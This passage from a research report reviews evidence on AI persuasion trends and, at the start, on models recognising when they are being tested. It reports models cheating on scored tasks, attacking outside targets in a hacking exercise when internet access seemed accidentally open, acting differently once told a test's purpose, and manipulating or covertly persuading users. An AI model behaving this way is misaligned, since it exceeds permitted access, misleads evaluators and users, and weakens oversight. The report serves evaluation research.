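Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. This may explain why one added sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. It revealed both that the model was being tested and that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is part of the purpose.

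Models are often wrong about what a test is for. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misjudged what was being measured in about 70% of samples. A model can therefore be very good at recognising tests and still unintentionally produce misleading results.

A model that mistakes real work for a test can be more dangerous than one that recognises a test. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. It was right, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do on a real network. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their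 environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

Testers can limit the problem by leaving out tasks in which a model mentions being tested. In its simulated coding work, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious misalignment flags for Astra than for Sol. When it left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but the check can't rule out awareness that the models didn't write down. OpenAI also combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with deliberate attempts to expose misaligned behaviour, according to *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026).

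Some outside testers have been unable to work around models' awareness of being tested. Ivanov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reports that Apollo gave this awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Recognising a test could also affect task horizons. A model that treats a task as a puzzle may look for loopholes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. OpenAI says Sol cheated because it was trained to be more persistent and to follow instructions more closely.

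## How much more persuasive are newer models than older ones?

Newer models are usually somewhat more persuasive than older ones, but no experiment has run the same test on many generations of models. The best estimate is that a model with ten times as much pre-training compute shifts opinions by about 1.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so post-training can matter more than model size.

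### How an experiment turns opinions into a number

Persuasion experiments randomly assign people to the persuasive AI or the control group. If participants could choose, those who chose the AI might be unusually open to changing their minds, and the measured effect would partly reflect that openness.

In an invented experiment with eight people, four talk to an AI that argues for a policy. Their ratings of the policy go from 40, 55, 30 and 75 to 52, 60, 45 and 79, so their average rises from 50 to 59. The other four chat with an AI about gardening, and their average rises from 50 to 52, perhaps because they read the question more carefully the second time.

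*persuasive effect = 59 − 52 = 7 points*

Without the control group, we would have credited the AI with 9 points.

Eight people are far too few for a real result, because a single stubborn participant could change it. If there are *n* people in each group and their final ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups is roughly:

*± 1.96 × s × √(2 ÷ n)*

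If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two groups of 200 people gives a margin of error of about 5 points, and comparing two groups of 5,000 gives a margin of 1 point. Researchers can narrow these margins by adjusting for each person's initial rating. The same calculation applies whether the second group is a control group or talks to another AI model. Since models often differ by only 1 to 4 points, researchers need thousands of participants to rank them.

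### The first three generations of Claude

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five Claude models from three generations. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated their support again. The claims were about issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration.

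Each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Among the small, cheap models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3.

Anthropic measured the change from people's first rating to their second, without subtracting the change in a control group. As a check, it showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. But people's views on space exploration could drift even if their beliefs about the freezing point of water didn't, so the check is little help in estimating drift on the opinion questions. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the effects, because drift would raise every model's score by about the same amount.

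The scores were also coarse. Most participants' ratings either stayed the same or moved by one point out of seven, and only three people rated each argument. Five models are too few to tell whether the later ones did better because they were larger, had better data or had different post-training.

### What size adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how model size affects persuasion in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 messages about ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Returns to size diminished sharply, and the frontier models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth as large or smaller.

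Much of the advantage of larger models seemed to come from basic competence. When the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Size may still have had some effect, but the result suggests that very small models are less persuasive because they ramble or go off topic, and that making a model larger adds little once it can write a sensible message. The best models already had the maximum score for coherence, so they could not become more persuasive by improving it.

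Tests with single messages don't measure how well a chatbot answers objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested conversations, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading its message. Single-message tests may therefore understate how persuasive newer models are.

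In conversation, persuasiveness kept rising with size. Across all 17 underlying models, ten times as much pre-training compute was associated with an increase of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The estimate was slightly higher, at 1.83 points, for openly available models that the researchers had post-trained identically. The largest of these used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which at that rate corresponds to an increase of nearly 7 points.

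A steady gain for each tenfold increase in compute means diminishing returns. If the first 1.6-point gain takes nine extra units of compute, the next takes ninety.

### Why a larger model can lose to a better-trained one

The pattern was much less clear among models post-trained by their developers, for which the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the 1.59 points found for all models together, so size may still help these models. But the persuasiveness of the four in the last of the three experiments clearly did not follow their order of size.

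| Model | Estimated compute, GPT-4o = 1 | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 12 | 9.1 points |

xAI's Grok 3 used about twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o, so on the overall trend it should have been 1.7 points more persuasive. But it was less than half a point more persuasive than the older version of GPT-4o and 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer one.

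In a head-to-head comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, slightly more than the difference between their figures in the table. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain that much from size alone.

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between the two versions are not public, so this comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference. It also covers only one pair of versions, and other updates might leave persuasiveness unchanged or even reduce it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran their own training experiments, where they knew exactly what had changed.

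In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used around 50 times as much compute.

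Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. The reward model helped the leading companies' models much less, adding 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may be so alike that picking the best one makes little difference. So these methods don't add 3 points to every model, and the most capable models may already have some of what the reward model added to Llama.

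The single-message results suggest one reason post-training matters so much. Larger models seem to persuade better partly because they are more competent, but all the leading models are now competent enough to hold a coherent political conversation. Post-training affects how a model uses its knowledge, including how many facts it cites and how directly it argues.

Tailoring arguments to the individual helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

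### More claims, and more false ones

The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. The researchers told models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random for each conversation. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques used by human campaigners did worse than that simple instruction. These were moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and personal stories).

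Each additional claim that a strategy produced was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' post-training. It also helps explain the result for GPT-4o. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and had its largest lead over the August 2024 version.

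These figures don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The strategies were assigned at random, but telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or write longer replies.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An AI with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. At those rates, a conversation with 25 claims under the instruction to use facts would contain about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 in a conversation with 10 claims under other instructions.

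Newer models weren't reliably more truthful either. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Among models with the same post-training, though, larger ones were more accurate, so the decline isn't due to size itself.

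Most of the evidence suggests that lying is not what makes models more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that models that make more and more claims run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

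In Anthropic's 2024 results, by contrast, the most persuasive of the four prompts overall was the one that allowed models to invent facts and sources. Readers saw single messages on unfamiliar subjects, so they had little knowledge to check claims against and couldn't ask about them. Invented evidence may be more persuasive under those conditions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a determined persuader could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They predicted an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across their conditions. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

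### Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later compared seven models from 2025, made by four developers, in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. Both experiments used the same two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants.

They reported the share of people who supported a policy, so their percentage points are not the same as points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. If everyone in a group moves from 45 to 48 out of 100, the average rises by 3 points, but the share of supporters stays at zero because nobody has crossed the midpoint. If everyone moves from 48 to 51, the average also rises by 3 points, but the share of supporters rises from zero to 100%. Converting one measurement into the other requires each person's rating.

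In the second experiment, from November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of participants to its side, after subtracting the shift in the control group. GPT-5 shifted 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. In the August experiment, which tested the models then available, Claude also came first, and Grok 4 came last on immigration and second to last on the minimum wage.

This ranking doesn't follow general ability. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, yet it was the weakest persuader of the four in November. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the new models beat campaign advertisements, while an older Claude model in an earlier study did not. But they didn't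 test any of the older models alongside the new ones, and Grok's low ranking suggests that general ability is at most part of the explanation.

The ranking also depends on the prompt. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt from the British experiments.

| Model | Tested | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
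| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in the November experiment under the plain prompt but the least persuasive under the information prompt, which cut its effect by nearly half. If we give each model the prompt that suits it better, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are practically equal, raising the share of people on the AI's side by 20.4 and 20.3 percentage points. Claude's overall lead comes from averaging the two prompts.

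Most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the drop for OpenAI's models appeared in both experiments. Persuasiveness fell slightly from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 with the information prompt but rose 3 points with the plain prompt.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by having an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten techniques, from citing sources to affirming the person's feelings. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person call their state representative, were associated with the largest shifts in opinion, and GPT-5 used them most under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers made no measurable difference, while directly rebutting the person was associated with smaller shifts.

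The researchers warn that these are only correlations. A chatbot is more likely to suggest that someone sign a petition if they are already changing their mind, so the call to action may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

It is harder to explain why evidence mattered so much more in the British study than in this one. The two studies used different models, and a prompt that made one model more informative could have made another dry. The choice of issues may matter too. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for years and probably know the main facts, whereas many of the 707 British statements were about less familiar topics. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, which is too few to check this explanation.

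### Tests by Google and xAI

Google has run its own persuasion experiments with people for several generations of Gemini. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 British participants. Some talked to a Gemini model that was instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulation. The others read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. The testers recorded changes of opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

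Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than the flashcards on most measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone decide, but Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made it more effective.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that on one measure, the odds of people switching sides, the result more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, although the intervals were so wide that this could have been chance. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was more persuasive and Google tested too few people to show it. Their objection to the sample size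 is sound, but the small sample also makes the doubling an unreliable estimate.

The next result showed no increase either. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This ratio is the chatbot group's odds of changing their minds divided by the flashcard readers' odds. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, their odds would be 0.25. The chatbot group's odds would then be 0.9, which means that 47% changed their minds. If only 5% of the flashcard readers did so, the same ratio would mean 16% of the chatbot group did. The advantage is 27 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, so the ratio can't be compared with results in percentage points without knowing what share of the flashcard readers changed their minds.

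The 3.6 is also the highest of several measures, so the others may have changed without affecting it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported only that Gemini 3.7 Flash has some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour and is below the company's alert threshold.

xAI's test doesn't involve people at all. In a game called MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. The opponent was a version of the small model Grok 3 Mini.

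This doesn't show a fall in persuasiveness, because steering a small model towards a word is a different skill from changing a person's opinion about taxes. When Anthropic tried using AI models instead of people to judge its arguments, the models' scores didn't correlate well with people's.

### Why there is no long series by release date

METR can give a 2026 model some of the same tasks it gave a 2023 model, but persuasion researchers need new participants for every round and usually also change the issues, the prompts and the type of control group. Anthropic tested single arguments about unfamiliar policies using a seven-point scale, Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations about British politics using a 100-point scale, and Chen and colleagues counted supporters of two American policies. A trend line through the three sets of results would mostly reflect these differences in method.

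Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both of their experiments, and the results show how much such choices matter. On immigration, its effect was 18.8 percentage points in August and 12.0 in November. The policies, recruitment website and model name were the same, but the chatbots argued for the same side with every participant in August and against each participant's existing view in November. The apparent drop of nearly 7 points is almost twice the gap between the most and least persuasive models in August.

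The direction of the argument had an even larger effect. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 26.2% of people towards the two policies when it argued for them, but only 11.8% against them when it argued the other side. A new model could look twice as persuasive as an old one just because its testers asked it to argue for the more popular side.

Grok 4 appears in both rounds, so the other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5, while OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind Grok 4 to 3.8 ahead. These gains of roughly 3 and 5 points weakly suggest that the newer models were more persuasive, and would be fast progress for models released less than five months apart. However, each gain has a sampling error of about 5 points either way, and the change in design may have suited some models better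 than others, so the gains are too uncertain to extend into a trend.

To repeat this kind of comparison for years, researchers would need to use the same reference model each time. Companies regularly withdraw or update their models, and some of the Gemini 2.5 versions that Kowal and colleagues wanted to compare are already unavailable. An openly available model would be a better reference because researchers can keep an exact copy.

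Developers' reasons to fund research on persuasion have varied. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, so it no longer has to measure persuasion in its safety reports for each new model. Five months later Google added a category for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs, which it calls harmful manipulation, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

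### Willingness to persuade

Some persuasion tests measure whether a model agrees to try, rather than how persuasive it is. The research organisation FAR.AI instructs models to persuade someone of a statement, ranging from harmless preferences about dessert to support for terrorism, and counts how often they try. In its February 2026 results, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases.

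Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's rate on these topics was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with more. The rate also fell to 75% when they removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the task as research. The jump for Gemini therefore doesn't mean that the model became almost three times as good at changing minds.

Low willingness is equally poor evidence of low skill. Claude models refused nearly all the extreme requests, but they had the highest average effect in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where they argued about ordinary policies and refused only once. A developer can train a model to turn down terrorist propaganda without making it worse at arguing about the minimum wage. Willingness and skill both matter to someone who wants to misuse a model, because a skilled model that refuses is of little use until they find a way around the refusal.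 They may not need to, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and train its refusals away, and with a reward model it became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

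## How do models compare with skilled human persuaders, and do the effects last?

In text conversations, frontier models change people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. But most of that change disappears within months, and a chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use changed opinions very little.

### From paid amateurs to champion debaters

Most earlier comparisons put chatbots against ordinary people recruited online, who often had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been assigned to promote, which could be right or wrong. Persuaders made their case by chat, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

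Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%. Claude's lead was larger when the assigned answer was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%). Accuracy was 70% for people who took the quiz alone and 55% when Claude was misleading them. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over people. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no particular skill, so the experiment didn't show whether AI would also beat experts.

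Hackenburg and colleagues tested that in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policies.

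| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 points (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 points (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 points (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 points (7.7 to 11.8) |

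AI's own effect was about 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments the estimate combines.

The researchers found the most persuasive online workers through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue, picking those they expected to argue best, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for every conversation, based on how they did compared with the AI.

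No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read the AI's instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

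### How much of the lead is typing speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

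The models argued about as well as the coached debaters when both wrote at the same pace, so their lead came mostly from how much they could write. The rules of the chat may have widened that lead, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaign worker could. People may also be more persuasive in speech, which none of these experiments tested.

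### Donations, petitions and votes

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a cause that suited the human canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 study bonus.

Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7, so Claude's effect was about three times as large. This ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11 to 18. Participants were giving away small sums they had just received, so the result may not carry over to a monthly donation from someone's own salary.

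Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight prompted strategies, giving information about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Ranking models by their effect on opinion may therefore be a poor guide to how well they get people to act.

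The evidence on voting covers only intentions. In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate before national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). On a 0 to 100 scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author, gives these figures in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland.

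David Rand, the study's senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 Americans, and one in ten Canadians and Poles, switched when asked how they would vote that day. He added that intentions are not the same as votes. The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than political advertisements, but the study did not compare them with human campaigners.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

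In all of these experiments, people had a conversation about a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. After the participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks.

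The first group used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. It was told to do so briefly and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but each member of the third group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

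Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were on a ballot. Covert argument shifted that share by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21. The gap looks wider on this yes-or-no count than on the full scale. None of these figures can be compared directly with the 13 points in the debater study.

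The most obvious reason for the gap is that many people in the covert group never received the message. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of its intended targets. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all users, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people the chatbot did argue with was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

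Timing explains some of the rest. The third group answered the questions right after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks before. Among those with a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. This estimate is rough because people who talk about the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't.

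The remaining gap is probably due to the difference between a passing remark and a sustained argument. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. This explanation is consistent with an earlier trial on the same platform, in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income.

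The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even they averaged fewer than two conversations containing the argument, so this is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds of them.

A determined company could use more forceful methods than this experiment did, such as training a model specifically to persuade or having it raise the subject more often. But users rated even the restrained version slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. After quiz takers had confidently kept a right answer against Claude's advice, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down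 from 72.6% before. Long contact with a persuasive AI can make people warier of it, at least when it is sometimes visibly wrong.

### What remains after weeks or months

Several of the studies went back to their participants later.

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates, Lin and colleagues | About a month | About a third of the effect |
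| British policies with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Social media, Velez and colleagues | Three weeks | 60% of the effect |
| British policies with AI, debater and canvasser study | Median 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| British policies with human persuaders, same study | Median 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, not distinguishable from zero |
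| Donations to Save the Children | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 people from the opinion experiments after ten months, the longest follow-up of persuasive AI conversations so far. AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen from more than 5 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up when they registered the study. Still, a change in opinion that lasts ten months is unlikely to be only politeness towards the researchers.

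Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. About 40% of the effect remained after one month and about a seventh after ten, whereas losing 60% every month would have left almost nothing by then. The two figures come from different models and issues, so this is only a rough picture.

Some effects fade much sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the change faded within a week. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations made people less sure of their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could make people surer.

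Velez and colleagues planned to question their participants again after four weeks but dropped the plan because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. It is also unclear whether regular conversations would renew a fading effect or whether people would tire of them.

### The limit set by the audience

Task horizon can keep growing as long as someone can supply longer tasks, but persuasion is limited by people's time and their own views. Participants in the experiments were unusually easy to reach because they had agreed to take part, were paid and usually gave the conversation their full attention. Outside a study, most people can end the conversation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

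The topic matters about as much as the persuader. Lin and colleagues found shifts of 2 to 4 points on Trump and Harris, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds, and of more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the ballot measure shift was the largest in the study and that people who knew less about politics were generally the easiest to persuade. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They would expect covert argument to have even less effect on views about abortion or immigration.

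In the debater study, AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already supported the position more. It was 8.7 points among people whose initial support was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose support was fairly high (the 75th). Part of that difference may arise because people who start near the top of the scale have little room to move up.

Reading time also limits how much more persuasive a model can become by writing more. An AI in the debater study wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, in six or seven replies of 294 words each. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes nearly eight minutes, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. Slowing the AI down cut its claims to about a third and its effect by about 4 points. If tripling the original number of claims added another 4 points, the AI would have to make about 110 claims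 in one conversation, and few people would read them all. A future model could choose better arguments instead.

### Why beating experts says little about speed

The debater study shows that AI persuasion has reached a high level, but not how fast it got there, because nobody had run the same test on earlier models. The effect was 13 points in 2026, and it could have been 12 points or 5 points two years earlier.

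The result also doesn't show when AI overtook the experts. Models beat the debaters the first time anyone ran this comparison, so they may have been ahead for some time. In a similar British experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with the debaters' 8.3. The two experiments used different issues and control groups, but this is at least a hint that AI had passed expert level more than a year before the result appeared.

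The lead also doesn't have to come from recent progress. Chatbots have always written faster than people, and this speed accounts for much of the models' advantage over the debaters. A model could therefore beat an expert at persuasion without arguing better, whereas an agent can't complete a week-long software project through writing speed alone.

The models also changed while the experiments were running. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, four months after the first conversations. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the estimates from their separate opinion experiments. This is weak evidence against very rapid growth in persuasiveness, because the experiments covered only a few months and weren't designed to compare generations of models. Researchers could still reconstruct some of the earlier trend by testing openly available models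 from 2023 and 2024 on the same ten policies and seeing which would have beaten the debaters' recorded results.

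## Can the three trends be put on one scale, and which is then fastest?

The three trends can be put on one scale in several ways, which don't all rank the same trend as fastest. Task horizon grows fastest under most of them, but much of its lead comes from the choice of unit. Situational awareness matches it under one reasonable conversion, and persuasion is fastest if the large jump between two versions of GPT-4o is typical. The conversions below are this report's own calculations from published figures.

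### Why the raw numbers don't compare

Task horizons are measured in human working time, which has a true zero and no ceiling, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. Not every scale allows such ratios. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of temperature, where 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

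Test scores and opinion ratings have upper limits, so neither can keep doubling. A model that scores zero on a test may still have some of the ability, if the questions were too hard for it.

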